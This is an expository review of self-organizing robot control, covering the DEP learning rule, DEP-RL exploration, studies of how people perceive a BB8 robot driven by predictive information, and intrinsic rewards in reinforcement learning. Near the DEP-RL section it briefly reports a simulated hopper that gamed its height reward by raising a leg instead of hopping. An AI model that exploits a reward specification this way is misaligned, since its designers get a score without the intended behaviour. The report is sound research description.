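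### Two joints and a chance lag

Two identical joints are enough to show how DEP turns a small difference in timing into a rhythm. Suppose both swing at the same rate and by the same amount, with joint 2 lagging behind joint 1 by an angle δ, where 360° is a full cycle. Let v′ come a sixth of a cycle, or 60°, after v. The average product of two such velocities is proportional to the cosine of the phase difference between them. Apart from a common factor, which the rescaling removes, the weights become

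C₁₁ = C₂₂ = cos 60°

C₁₂ = cos(60° + δ)

C₂₁ = cos(60° − δ)

| Lag of joint 2 | Weight from each joint to itself | Weight from joint 2 to joint 1 | Weight from joint 1 to joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40° | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0.50 | −0.87 | 0.87 |

With no lag, both motors receive the same command, and the joints settle into a shared posture. With a lag of 90°, the weights form a rotation. When the joints are at (1, 0), the commands are (0.50, 0.87), which is where the joints would be a sixth of a cycle later. So the controller commands the movement already under way, and that movement renews the correlations that produced the weights. Der and Martius use this argument to show that a regular rhythm can sustain itself.

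Now suppose a bump sets the joints swinging with a lag of 40°. The resulting weights make joint 1 pull joint 2 strongly along behind it, while joint 2 pushes joint 1 weakly the other way. In a simplified loop where each command becomes the next reading, these weights produce a rhythm with a lag of 90°, but joint 2 swings farther than joint 1. If the motors' limits then even out the two swings, the pair reaches the self-sustaining pattern in the last row. With an initial lag below 30°, the joints in this example would stop in a fixed posture.

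In *Reach Space Analysis of Baseline Differential Extrinsic Plasticity Control*, Birrell, Abdulali and Iida (2022) simulated a loop of this kind with two neurons and no body. Depending on the starting values, it ended up rotating, jumping back and forth between two points, or at rest.

Researchers often build in the lag from the start by giving the controller extra copies of each joint's sensor readings, delayed by a fraction of a second. The delay makes rhythms more likely and influences their frequency.

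### Whether the rule has an objective

Der and Martius arrived at the 2015 rule by modifying Hebb's rule, not by deriving it from an objective function. *In Search for the Neural Mechanisms of Individual Development* (Der, 2016) presents a closely related rule as a way of working up from the synapse. It contrasts this approach with starting from an objective, such as predictive information (PI), empowerment, free energy or the time-loop error, and working down to a rule.

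The later work on the tendon-driven arm does include a derivation, but it begins with a requirement that is itself postulated. In *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (Der and Martius, 2016), the motor commands must equal what the inverse model recovers from the next sensor readings:

a = M s′

Since the robot doesn't have its next readings yet, Der and Martius replace them with a prediction based on recent velocity correlations. After further simplifications, they add a division by the squared speed, which helps prevent long pauses, and arrive at DEP. A motionless robot with all its commands at zero satisfies the requirement perfectly, just as it satisfies a rule that only reduces prediction error. The robot moves because the researchers also set κ high enough to make rest unstable.

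Each DEP update does lower the expression ½‖C‖² − (M v′)ᵀ C v if the velocities v and v′ are treated as fixed. But changing C changes the robot's next velocities, so the expression may not fall over time as the robot moves. The squared mismatch that Der and Martius described in their other 2016 paper on the arm also depends on simplifying assumptions. "No stated objective" is therefore accurate about how they found the rule, but it doesn't mean that no objective could be written for it. The 2016 preprint refers to a "generic drive" toward velocity correlations.

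Der and Martius call the homeokinetic and PI rules precursors of DEP, and the equations support this. DEP multiplies velocities instead of the deviations used in the Hebbian part of the TiPI rule, and it replaces TiPI's anti-Hebbian part with decay and rescaling. It also avoids the matrix inversions that Der and Martius consider implausible in a brain.

DEP and homeokinesis differ more in the behavior they produce than in their equations. Homeokinesis mostly strengthens weak responses, while DEP strengthens correlations that are already strong, which favors a single rhythm involving many joints. In their later arm study, Der and Martius accordingly contrast the low-dimensional movements of DEP with the high-dimensional ones produced by maximizing PI.

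### Crawling, walking and turning a wheel

Each simulated experiment began with all weights and thresholds at zero, so something outside the controller had to cause the first movement. The humanoid, which had 18 motorized joints, was started with a short drop. It landed on its feet, fell onto its arms and ended up face down, and the impact moved its joints slightly. Its hips began to sway, other movements came and went, and about four and a half minutes into the video it settled into a steady forward crawl. Der and Martius attribute the direction to the robot's body, since the lower legs make it hard to crawl backward on hands and knees. With weaker arms, the robot crawled lower.

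The six-legged robot needed more help. Its body is almost the same front to back, and in most runs with an unstructured inverse model it swayed or jumped on the spot. The researchers therefore added delayed copies of 12 sensor readings and wrote some of a gait's relations between legs into M by hand. One version specified that neighboring legs on the same side should swing in opposite directions. Within seconds, the robot began to walk with its left and right legs in step. After its front legs got stuck on something, it changed to the tripod gait common in insects, with three legs on the ground at a time. Another version, which specified a fixed delay between neighboring legs and opposite movement on the two sides, led straight to the tripod gait. Shortening the sensor delay then produced two more gaits. In this form of guided self-organization, the researchers specified which legs should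 move together or apart, and the robot's body and the ground helped determine the full gait.

The weights that DEP finds can also work without DEP. Der and Martius copied the six-legged robot's weights at several moments, froze them and switched from one set to another. The robot reproduced every gait and changed smoothly between them. In this respect it resembles the six-legged robot driven by TiPI, not the armband.

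In the wheel experiment, the humanoid sat fixed to a stool with its hands attached to the cranks of a wheel. It first pushed the wheel irregularly back and forth, and later turned it steadily. The wheel had to be heavy for its momentum to push back on the arms strongly enough to affect the correlations. When someone turned the wheel the other way, the controller soon adopted the new direction.

When a second wheel was attached to its feet, the robot turned that one first, because the leg movement was simpler to find. Two robots attached to opposite cranks of one wheel also came to turn it together. They exchanged no signals, but each could move the other's joints through the wheel. Turning the wheel looks like the obvious task to an observer, partly because the researchers had attached the robots' hands to a device that allows little other movement.

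Some tests with the related 2016 rule show how much the surroundings contribute to movement. A simulated snake crawled or rolled sideways on the ground and often reversed when it hit a wall. When Der switched off gravity, the snake lost contact with the ground and its coordinated movement soon broke down. When the six-legged robot was dropped so that all its feet landed together, it kept hopping. In both cases the ground transmitted forces between parts of the body and helped keep them in time.

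### The muscle-driven arm

*Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* (Der and Martius, 2017) describes in more detail the physical arm that shook a bottle and turned a wheel. The arm has 11 artificial muscles, two of which were disconnected. In each muscle, a motor winds up a tendon attached to a spring. Each sensor reading combines the tendon's length with the spring's compression, so a load on the arm changes the readings even if the motors do nothing. Copies of the nine readings, delayed by half a second, bring the total to 18. The researchers used the same controller for every object and started its weights at zero each time.

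| Object | What people arranged | What the arm did |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a string | Hung it from the tip of the arm | Swung it in a steady circle |
| Half-filled bottle | Fixed it to the tip, either horizontally or vertically | Shook it roughly along the bottle's length |
| Weighted bar that turns like a wheel | Fastened the tip to its crank and, in one set-up, gave it a push | Kept it turning |
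| Brush | Put a table 5 centimeters above the arm's resting position and guided the arm by hand for part of the run | Wiped the table in slowly changing patterns |

In the recordings with the weight on a string, the motor commands and the spring forces started out of step and locked together after about 33 seconds. When someone shortened the string at 66 seconds, the circular movement broke down at once. Der and Martius explain that the swinging weight exerts small but regular forces on the springs, and that DEP picks up any regular signal that lasts about as long as τ, here one second. The arm then moves in time with the weight and makes it swing farther.

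The evidence that the water guides the shaking is weaker. In the 2016 preprint, Der and Martius report that a bottle with only a little water produced short-lived rhythms, while a half-filled one produced longer-lasting ones. More water splashes harder but also makes the bottle heavier, and they describe no test with a solid weight to separate the two effects. They also found that the shaking stopped as soon as someone held the post supporting the arm. The post had been swaying too, so it was as much a part of the rhythm as the water.

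The arm, object and controller settle into a joint rhythm that depends on the object. Der and Martius therefore suggest that the arm "may be said to recognize the object's identity". This claim is stronger than the recordings support, and nothing in the controller labels the object or compares it with another.

People can also teach the arm a movement by hand. In one test, someone moved it back and forth for about 15 seconds, and the researchers then froze its weights. The arm continued the movement after the person let go. In another test, the researchers added a camera that tracked a green object on the tip of the arm, and turned the camera during a steady movement. The movement changed and at one point stopped, and a new one appeared about 15 seconds later. The camera had therefore become part of the loop, although the researchers had tripled the weights of its signals to give them more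 influence relative to the nine muscle readings.

### Steering the rule toward a chosen movement

None of these robots can be commanded to move its hand to a particular place. Birrell and colleagues tried to add this ability in a very simple case. They connected the outputs of a two-neuron DEP controller directly to its inputs, with no sensors or environment. DEP then becomes differential Hebbian learning with decay and rescaling, because nothing outside the controller can affect the weights. The two outputs set the joint angles of a simulated arm with two half-meter segments.

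A search program tried different starting weights to find ones that brought the arm to a target. Each of the four weights could take eight values, giving 4,096 combinations, and the program ran each combination for up to 20,000 steps. The search succeeded if the tip of the arm came within a centimeter of the target at any step. All 100 trials, from 10 starting positions to 10 targets, succeeded. So did all 25 trials in which the arm had to draw a circle of a given radius, although for these the researchers used a formula that turns a steady rotation in the controller into a circular motion of the hand.

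The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the arm only had to pass through the target, not stop there, and it often took a long detour. One search succeeded after 179 attempts, but another needed 1,541, and one of the circles took 3,412. With so many long paths, some would probably pass near the target even under a different rule, and Birrell and colleagues include no such comparison. They acknowledge that the method gives up the response to the environment that makes DEP interesting. They also found that the distinct regions of starting values in an earlier map of DEP's rhythms came from a programming error that reset the weights at the second step, which illustrates how much the field relies on simulation without a full theory.

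### DEP as exploration for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent must try different actions to find out which ones earn a reward. In *DEP-RL*, Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022) replaced random trials with self-organized movement, an idea that Martius and colleagues had left untested. They used DEP on simulated bodies with up to 120 muscles.

Random trials work badly in such bodies because independent commands cancel out. Suppose n muscles act on one joint, each supplies 1/n of the maximum force, and each receives its own random command with variance σ². The variance of the total force is σ²/n. With 300 actuators per joint, the typical random force is about one-seventeenth of what a single full-strength actuator would produce. Muscles on opposite sides of a joint also pull against each other, and brief twitches have little effect because muscles respond slowly. Commands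 that rise and fall together avoid the cancellation, and DEP produces them because it links muscles whose lengths change together. The only prior knowledge it requires is which sensor belongs to which muscle, and that a muscle shortens when active.

Schumacher and colleagues first tested exploration without task learning. They took a two-joint arm and replaced its two motor commands with as many as 600 redundant ones. As the number of commands grew, several kinds of random noise covered less of the arm's reach, even though the researchers tuned the noise separately for each case. DEP, which they had tuned once on a different arm, covered the reachable area in every case.

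The learning method combines DEP with a standard algorithm called MPO. At the start of training, DEP alone moves the body, and the learner stores this experience. After that, the learned policy, which chooses actions to earn reward, is normally in control, but after each of its actions there is a small chance that DEP takes over for a fixed number of steps. In the arm-reaching tasks the chance was 1 percent and the takeover lasted 20 steps, so DEP was in control about a sixth of the time. For the running ostrich, the settings imply that DEP was in control less than 0.2 percent of the time. DEP keeps updating its weights while the policy acts, so its movements start from the current gait. An alternative, adding DEP's commands to the policy's, had led to chaotic movement.

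For tasks with a target, the researchers also tried hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the body ended up. The table gives the best result with and without DEP, averaged over all of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as final skill.

| Task | Muscles | Best without DEP | Best with DEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm reaches a point | 6 | 85% success | 95% success |
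| Human arm reaches a point | 50 | 65% success | 82% success |
| Ostrich's neck reaches a point | 52 | 88% success | 90% success |
| Human hops | 18 | Score 0 | Score 472 |
| Human runs | 18 | Score 1,395 | Score 1,601 |
| Ostrich runs | 120 | Score 4,064 | Score 4,432 |

DEP helped most with hopping, where the agent earned a reward only when its center of mass rose above 1.08 meters. MPO alone never reached that height, so it received no reward to learn from. For the ostrich's neck, hindsight replay did nearly as well without DEP. In running, scores overlapped considerably between training runs, but all five human runners trained with DEP learned to alternate their legs, compared with one of five without it. The ostrich learned faster at first with DEP, and its best policy reached the highest speed yet recorded for that model, but average scores were about equal by the end of training.

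Schumacher and colleagues then froze the policies and added steps and slopes that were absent in training. The policies trained with DEP performed best, except for one of the five hoppers, which did poorly on the slopes. It had learned to raise its center of mass by lifting a leg above its shoulders instead of hopping, because the reward was for height rather than for hopping itself.

The reward determines what these agents finally do, so they are not task-free. DEP contributes coordinated movements for the learner to select from. The study also does not show how well the method would work on real muscles. Most of the simulations used tendons that cannot stretch, which make the body's pose easier to work out from muscle lengths, and the human model with elastic tendons still did not move like a person. Other approaches that Schumacher and colleagues describe depend on more outside knowledge,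 such as recordings of real animals, rewards shaped by hand, or a first stage that groups muscles working together.

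## How people judged a robot driven by predictive information

Most descriptions of task-free robots as exploring, wrestling or trying to get out come from the people who built them. Other observers might well use similar words, because even very simple movement can suggest a purpose. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a door. They asked 34 women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at the end. All the others saw living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a girl.

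In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people and asked about the shapes' motives. Thirty-three said the disc went into the "house" out of fear or for protection. Heider and Simmel attribute this agreement largely to timing, since the disc goes in while the triangles are fighting.

However, Heider and Simmel had scripted the film, moving cardboard pieces by hand between exposures to stage a fight and a chase, so the viewers partly recovered a story that was already there. They also showed the film backward, a sequence nobody had composed, to another 44 viewers. All but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more. But the questions, such as what kind of person the big triangle was, already implied that the shapes were people.

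A robot driven by predictive information (PI) has no script in either direction, and people can push it to see how it responds.

### The robot at the edge of the table

In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019) report what they believe was the first experiment on how people perceive a robot driven by predictive information. They used the Sphero BB8, a commercial ball-shaped robot based on a *Star Wars* character. A two-wheeled vehicle inside the ball drives it, and a magnet keeps the head on top, facing the direction of travel.

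Sixteen people, all with a background in computer science, spent about ten minutes with each of two versions of the robot. In the adaptive version, the rule for time-local predictive information (TiPI) kept updating the controller at a high rate. For the other version, the researchers ran the same rule for five minutes beforehand and then froze the controller.

The table had a hill, a pit and one open side, where the participant stood. The researchers told participants that the robot would explore, and asked them to look for its strategy and keep it from falling off. They expected people to think that a robot heading for the open side was coming toward them. One participant did suggest that it might want attention. Scheunemann's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), quotes three others who called the adaptive robot "suicidal"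 or wrote that it needed help "not to kill itself".

The robot could not sense the edge, because its sensors measured tilt, acceleration and turning speed, which the edge does not affect until the robot starts to fall. The adaptive robot tended to drive straight until something stopped it, which took it to the open side more often and made it look reckless. The frozen robot mostly circled to the left and seldom got there, which made it look careful, and some participants thought it was more alert.

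After each version, participants filled in two standard questionnaires, and the researchers compared each person's two sets of ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly on any scale. They tended to be higher for the frozen robot on Perceived Intelligence (p = 0.244, r = 0.41) and for the adaptive one on Warmth (p = 0.366, r = 0.32). An r of 0.1 is usually considered a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

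Scheunemann and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the size of r that participants found the adaptive robot less intelligent. The p value was 0.244, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large. The thesis also gives a smaller r, 0.30, for the same 16 people. In their later paper, the researchers say that the trouble at the edge made participants judge the robot less competent, but the Competence ratings barely differed (p = 0.798).

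Three remarks and a non-significant difference are weak evidence of how people in general would see the robot. They do suggest that the misreading arose because participants, who had to keep the robot on the table, naturally judged its good sense by whether it stayed there.

### The robotologist task

For the main study, Scheunemann and colleagues removed the open edge and the suggestion of a purpose. They put the robot on a round table 91 centimeters across, surrounded by a low foam wall. Twenty-four participants spent about five minutes with each version, half starting with the adaptive robot and half with the frozen one. They could walk around the table and nudge or block the robot with a wand tipped with a table tennis ball.

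Participants were asked only to find out whether the two robots behaved differently. The researchers call this a "robotologist" design, by analogy with naturalists who study animals. It gave participants a reason to watch the robots closely and prod them, but no standard for judging how well the robots were doing. If they had been asked to keep a robot on a table, for example, they would have thought better of a robot that stayed there.

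The table shows how much higher participants rated the adaptive robot. V is the statistic from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two ratings. It is low when few people rated the frozen robot higher, or when they rated it only slightly higher.

| Scale | Range | Estimated difference | V | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1–7 | 0.83 | 27.5 | 0.007 | 0.555 |
| Competence | 1–7 | 0 | 138.5 | 0.988 | 0.003 |
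| Discomfort | 1–7 | 0.25 | 54 | 0.287 | 0.217 |
| Anthropomorphism | 1–5 | 0.90 | 26 | 0.002 | 0.635 |
| Animacy | 1–5 | 0.83 | 30.5 | 0.002 | 0.636 |
| Likeability | 1–5 | 0.40 | 38 | 0.038 | 0.424 |
| Perceived Intelligence | 1–5 | 0.10 | 126 | 0.715 | 0.075 |

The researchers had predicted the difference in Warmth, and they had predicted no difference in Competence or Perceived Intelligence. They had not expected the large effects on Anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems) and Animacy (how alive it seems). The result for Likeability would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing seven scales.

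Scheunemann and colleagues take the similar Competence ratings as a sign that participants did not think the robots had a goal that one could achieve better than the other. The ratings are compatible with that interpretation, but they don't establish that the robots seemed equally competent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.58 points in favor of the frozen robot to 0.83 points in favor of the adaptive one, which includes a difference as large as the one in Warmth.

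### Warmth and perceived intent

A higher Warmth rating for the adaptive robot does not necessarily show that people saw intentions in it. In social psychology, Warmth is a judgment of whether someone means well, and Competence is a judgment of whether they can act on their intentions. But the questionnaire computes Warmth from six words: happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate and emotional. A participant can find a robot social and organic without having any idea what it is trying to do.

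The preliminary study came closer to measuring the goals people ascribe to the robot, because participants described its strategy in their own words. The study's original hypotheses were about whether the robot would seem lifelike, competent and intelligent. Scheunemann explains in the thesis that the focus moved to Warmth after those results came in. Scheunemann also came to doubt that an observer could see any particular goal in a robot that merely excites its sensors in predictable ways.

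### Movement or adaptation

Scheunemann and colleagues describe the two behaviors in the main study as very similar and hard to tell apart by eye. If so, the ratings would have to reflect something subtler, such as how the robot's responses changed over the five minutes. But most participants found the robots very different. According to the thesis, they answered 5 when asked, on a scale from 1 to 5, how different the second robot was from the first.

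Besides adaptation, the robots differed in their controls and sensors. The adaptive one set the speed of each wheel directly, so it could reverse, spin and wobble. The frozen one sent its commands through a built-in balancing controller, which kept it mostly upright and let it drive only forward. The adaptive robot received its wheel speeds as sensor input, while the frozen one received tilt angles. The researchers had also adjusted the adaptive robot's starting weights by hand so that it would set off as gently as the frozen one.

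Small differences in movement can affect such ratings even when the robot does not adapt. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, a 2025 study of robot-arm timing, ten people compared versions of the same arm movement using three scales from one of the BB8 questionnaires. A longer stop before lifting raised ratings of Perceived Intelligence, and a faster withdrawal raised ratings of Animacy. The BB8's wobbling and reversing could also have made it seem more alive.

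Scheunemann and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in Animacy could come from the robot's movement, its reactivity or its intrinsic motivation, and that their data cannot show which. They still attribute the difference in Warmth mainly to intrinsic motivation, because in the preliminary study the adaptive robot scored higher on Warmth even though the frozen one scored slightly higher on Animacy. This argument is weak, because neither of those differences was significant.

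### Replaying another robot's changes

A third experiment dealt with this problem much better. Thirty-six people each met three versions of the BB8, all of which controlled their wheels directly. Two were adaptive, while the third changed its controller's weights by replaying a recording from an earlier TiPI run.

The replaying robot therefore varied its movement much as an adaptive robot does, and it still reacted to a nudge through its current weights. But unlike in an adaptive robot, the nudge could not affect how those weights changed next.

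The replaying robot and one of the adaptive robots also had a sensor for the distance to the wand. Comparing these two shows the effect of adaptation most clearly, because they had the same sensors and motor control. The difference in Animacy disappeared (p = 0.959, r = 0.009), which suggests that the large effect in the main study came mostly from the way the robots moved. Participants still rated the adaptive robot higher on Warmth, by 0.42 points out of 7 (p = 0.049, r = 0.328), about half the difference in the main study.

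The replaying robot and the adaptive robot without a distance sensor differed by only 0.17 points in perceived Warmth, which was not significant (p = 0.389, r = 0.144). Scheunemann concludes that intrinsic motivation is the main source of the perceived Warmth. The evidence is thin, since it depends on one of three pairwise comparisons, with a p value just under 0.05. Adaptation may make the robot seem a little warmer, but the experiment does not support the large effect that the main study seemed to show.

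The sensor itself mattered more for Likeability. Participants rated the adaptive robot without the sensor about half a point higher out of 5 than each of the other two robots (p = 0.002 and p = 0.006). Both of those robots had the sensor, but they did not share a rule for changing their weights.

Scheunemann, Cuijpers and Salge (2020), in *Warmth and Competence to Predict Human Preference of Robot Behavior*, used the same experiment to study which robot people would choose to meet again. Thirteen chose the adaptive robot with the distance sensor, 11 the one without it and 7 the replaying robot, while 5 had no preference. These numbers do not show a reliable preference for any version, but individuals tended to choose the robot they had rated highest for Warmth or Competence.

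### When people see a purpose

*ELEGNT* (2025) looked more directly at the intentions people see in robots. It compared expressive and purely functional movements in a non-humanoid robot. Some participants ascribed attention and intentions to the robot even when its movements were only functional. Participants were more likely to call it a "tool" when it moved little.

*Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) describes how passersby interpreted robotic benches moving around a public arcade. Many took the benches as an invitation to sit down. One person thought they were nudging people toward a sculpture, and another thought they were lining up as a barrier. Five people were unsure until the benches lined up symmetrically. One of them explained that "we saw the second one also moving, so it was for us". Seeing the second bench move led them to see a purpose in the first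 one's movement, much as the triangles' fight had given viewers a reason for the disc going indoors.

What people say about a robot can also differ from how they act around it. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) tested a robot that signaled on which side it would pass people in a hallway. Pedestrians rated the robot as more competent when it adapted the passing side to them. When they had a distracting task, their ratings no longer differed significantly between strategies, but one form of signaling still improved a behavioral measure of coordination. The BB8 experiments relied on questionnaires and did not measure whether participants treated the robot as if it had a goal, for example by blocking its path to see whether it would find a way around.

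## Predictive information among the intrinsic rewards of reinforcement learning

The learning rule in the adaptive BB8 moved the controller's parameters along the gradient of time-local predictive information (TiPI), without a reward signal. Most current research on intrinsic motivation instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a number, the reward, after each step and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Predictive information (PI) fits the usual form of a reward less easily than some of the many other intrinsic rewards researchers have proposed.

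### Reward, policy and return

A policy π gives the probability of each action a after each reading s, so it does the job of the controller. After the action, the agent gets its next reading s′ and a reward r. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. It may therefore accept low rewards for a while to reach a place where rewards are high, whereas a TiPI robot follows only the local slope.

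In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) distinguish external rewards, which can depend on anything in the world, such as the robot's position, from intrinsic rewards, which can depend only on the sensor readings, the commands and the state of the controller.

### The rival objectives

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, sort intrinsic objectives into three families: curiosity, entropy and competency.

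Curiosity objectives depend on the agent's forward model. The simplest rewards prediction error, which one can measure as the surprise of the next reading:

r = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

An agent with this reward seeks out whatever its model predicts badly. Learning progress rewards the improvement in the model instead:

r = error before the update − error after it

This agent practices what it is getting better at, and moves on when it stops improving. Information gain is similar but concerns beliefs. If w stands for a possible way the world might work,

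r = Σ p_new(w) log₂ [p_new(w) / p_old(w)]

where p_old and p_new are the agent's beliefs before and after the latest reading. The agent performs actions that settle open questions about the world.

Entropy objectives reward variety whether or not the agent learns from it. For state-visitation entropy,

r = −log₂ d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends at s. Rare readings earn more, so the agent spreads its visits evenly. The maximum occupancy principle, one of the objectives that Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyze in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, rewards varied actions and varied consequences:

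r = −log₂ π(a | s) − log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

Competency objectives concern the agent's influence on its surroundings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions could carry to its later sensor readings. For a single step from reading s, this is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

with the maximum over all ways of choosing the action A. The agent goes where its actions could make the most perceptible difference. Skill discovery applies a similar idea to whole behaviors. Its best-known version is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". DIAYN gives the agent a random label Z at the start of each run and maximizes

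I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

The agent develops a different behavior for each label, so that its readings reveal its label. The second term keeps its actions varied within each behavior.

Surprise minimization reverses curiosity:

r = log₂ p(s′)

where p is the agent's model of the readings it usually gets. The agent seeks familiar readings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is the best-known theory of this kind. It has the agent minimize

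F = E_q[log q(w) − log p(s, w)]

where w is the hidden state of the world, q is the agent's belief about it, and E_q is an average over that belief. F is never smaller than the surprise −log p(s), so lowering F keeps surprise down. Chen and Prokopenko do not count this as a purely intrinsic motivation, because the model p can include outcomes the agent is set up to prefer.

Predictive information (PI) rewards varied sensor readings, as entropy objectives do, but penalizes much the same unpredictability that prediction-error curiosity rewards. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) treats PI, empowerment, free energy and knowledge seeking as alternative motivations within one perception-action loop.

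### A dark room, a television and a toy

A very small world is enough to show how these objectives differ. An agent chooses one of three rooms and stays there, pressing one of four buttons at each step. In the dark room, the agent's sensor reading never changes. In the second room, a television shows one of four pictures at random, whichever button the agent presses. In the third, a toy shows the picture assigned to the button just pressed. The table gives the highest average value of each objective per step, in bits, once the agent knows how all three rooms work.

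| Objective | Dark room | Television | Toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Learning progress or information gain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State-visitation entropy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum occupancy | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DIAYN, label information only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Surprise minimization | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| One-step PI | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Prediction error and maximum occupancy keep the agent at the television, a failure researchers call the "noisy TV" problem. Surprise minimization lets it sit in the dark or press the same button forever. DIAYN leads it to the toy only if the action term is given less weight. At full weight, all three rooms tie at 2 bits, because random button presses earn that much action entropy in any room.

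An agent rewarded for learning progress or information gain stops watching the television once it knows that the pictures are random, but this depends on what the information is about. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent counts information about the current state of the world, a fair die supplies ln 6 nats with every throw.

Estimates can also mislead an agent that has the right objective. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) simulated a grid with slippery ice, where movement is random, and lava, which ends the run. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it kept trying to predict its random movement on the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting place. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the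 grid and discovered more per death.

Empowerment and PI both favor the toy. Empowerment there is 2 bits whatever the agent does, because it measures what the agent could do. PI is 2 bits only if the agent's present reading determines its next press, for instance when it presses the four buttons in a fixed order. If it presses at random, or always presses the same button, PI is zero.

Chen and Prokopenko found the same difference in a simulated magnet, a grid of 2,500 spins that point up or down. They treated each spin as an agent that can flip and that senses whether it agrees with its neighbors. When the spins influence one another strongly, they line up and almost never flip, so PI is close to zero. Empowerment is highest there, because a flip would change the spin's reading unmistakably. PI peaked when the spins influenced one another less strongly and kept flipping.

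An agent that cycles through the toy's four pictures forever already has the highest possible one-step PI, so it has no incentive to do anything new. Belikov calls this failure "camping on a toy" and argues that it affects all information-based rewards. Belikov expects a similar collapse in a version of PI for agents that paint pictures, where the agent would paint the same checkerboard in every episode. To prevent this, Belikov proposes changing the world as well as the reward. If every action used energy and a tired agent lost control of its movements, it would have to leave the toy to find food. Belikov outlines experiments to test this but reports no results.

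### Why no fixed reward can equal PI

If the rules of the world don't change, empowerment depends only on the agent's state, so one can write it down once as a table of rewards and use it with any reinforcement learning program. Predictive information (PI) can't be written as such a table, and an example with a two-valued sensor is enough to prove this.

Suppose the agent can either keep the sensor's value or switch it, and suppose some fixed reward r(s, a, s′) had an average equal to one-step predictive information under every policy. The average weights each transition's reward by how often that transition occurs, so if one policy's transition frequencies are the average of two other policies' frequencies, its average reward must be the average of theirs.

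In the long run, a policy that switches with probability 0.1 stays at 0 in 45 percent of steps, stays at 1 in 45 percent, and changes in each direction in 5 percent. A policy that switches with probability 0.9 stays at each value in 5 percent of steps and changes in each direction in 45 percent. The average of the two is 25 percent for each of the four transitions, the same as a fair coin produces. Including the action doesn't change these averages, because the action is always "keep" when the value stays the same and "switch" when it changes.

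Any fixed reward must therefore give the coin the average of the other two policies' values. Those two policies each have a PI of 0.53 bits, so a fixed reward that matched their PI would give the coin 0.53 as well. But the coin's PI is zero, so no fixed reward can match PI for all three policies.

Discounting does not help. If the sensor starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability, the frequencies are the same at every step, so the return is the average reward times a constant. State-visitation entropy has the same problem. A sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor stuck at 1 both have zero entropy, but the average of their frequencies has an entropy of 1 bit.

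### A reward that depends on the current policy

The proof rules out a fixed reward, but not one that changes with the agent's behavior. The natural choice is

r(s, s′) = ln [p(s′ | s) / p(s′)]

with both probabilities taken from what the agent does under its current policy. The reward is positive when the next reading is more likely after the present one than it is overall. Its average is the one-step PI by definition.

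| Probability of switching | Reward for keeping the value (nats) | Reward for switching (nats) | Average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.61 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

An average of 0.37 nats equals 0.53 bits. The same transition is rewarded under one policy and penalized under another, so the reward strengthens whatever habit the agent already has. At exactly 0.5, the reward favors neither habit, and a chance deviation determines which one develops.

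A reward that changes as the agent learns might seem to make learning unreliable, but for small steps it does not. A small change in the policy alters PI in two ways: it changes how often each transition occurs, and it changes the rewards themselves. The second effect is

Σ p(s, s′) × change in [ln p(s, s′) − ln p(s) − ln p(s′)]

Multiplying a probability by the change in its logarithm gives the change in the probability. Each of the three terms is therefore a sum of changes in probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. So the agent can treat its current rewards as fixed, improve its policy slightly, and then recalculate the rewards.

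Large steps can fail. With the rewards from the first row of the table, the best policy is never to switch, which seems to earn 0.59 nats at every step. But a sensor that never switches always has the same value, so its PI is zero.

The rule for the chain of wheeled robots already used this ratio to score commands. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, use nearly the same ratio with the opposite sign. Their method, C-TeC, rewards an agent when its present state and action say little about the states it reaches later:

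r = −ln [p(future state | s, a) / p(future state)]

C-TeC estimates the ratio by training a network to match each present with its future. Noise that is new at every step does not help the network do this, and the agent explored as well with a noisy television as without one. In simulated mazes, four-legged and humanoid robots covered more ground with C-TeC than with earlier methods.

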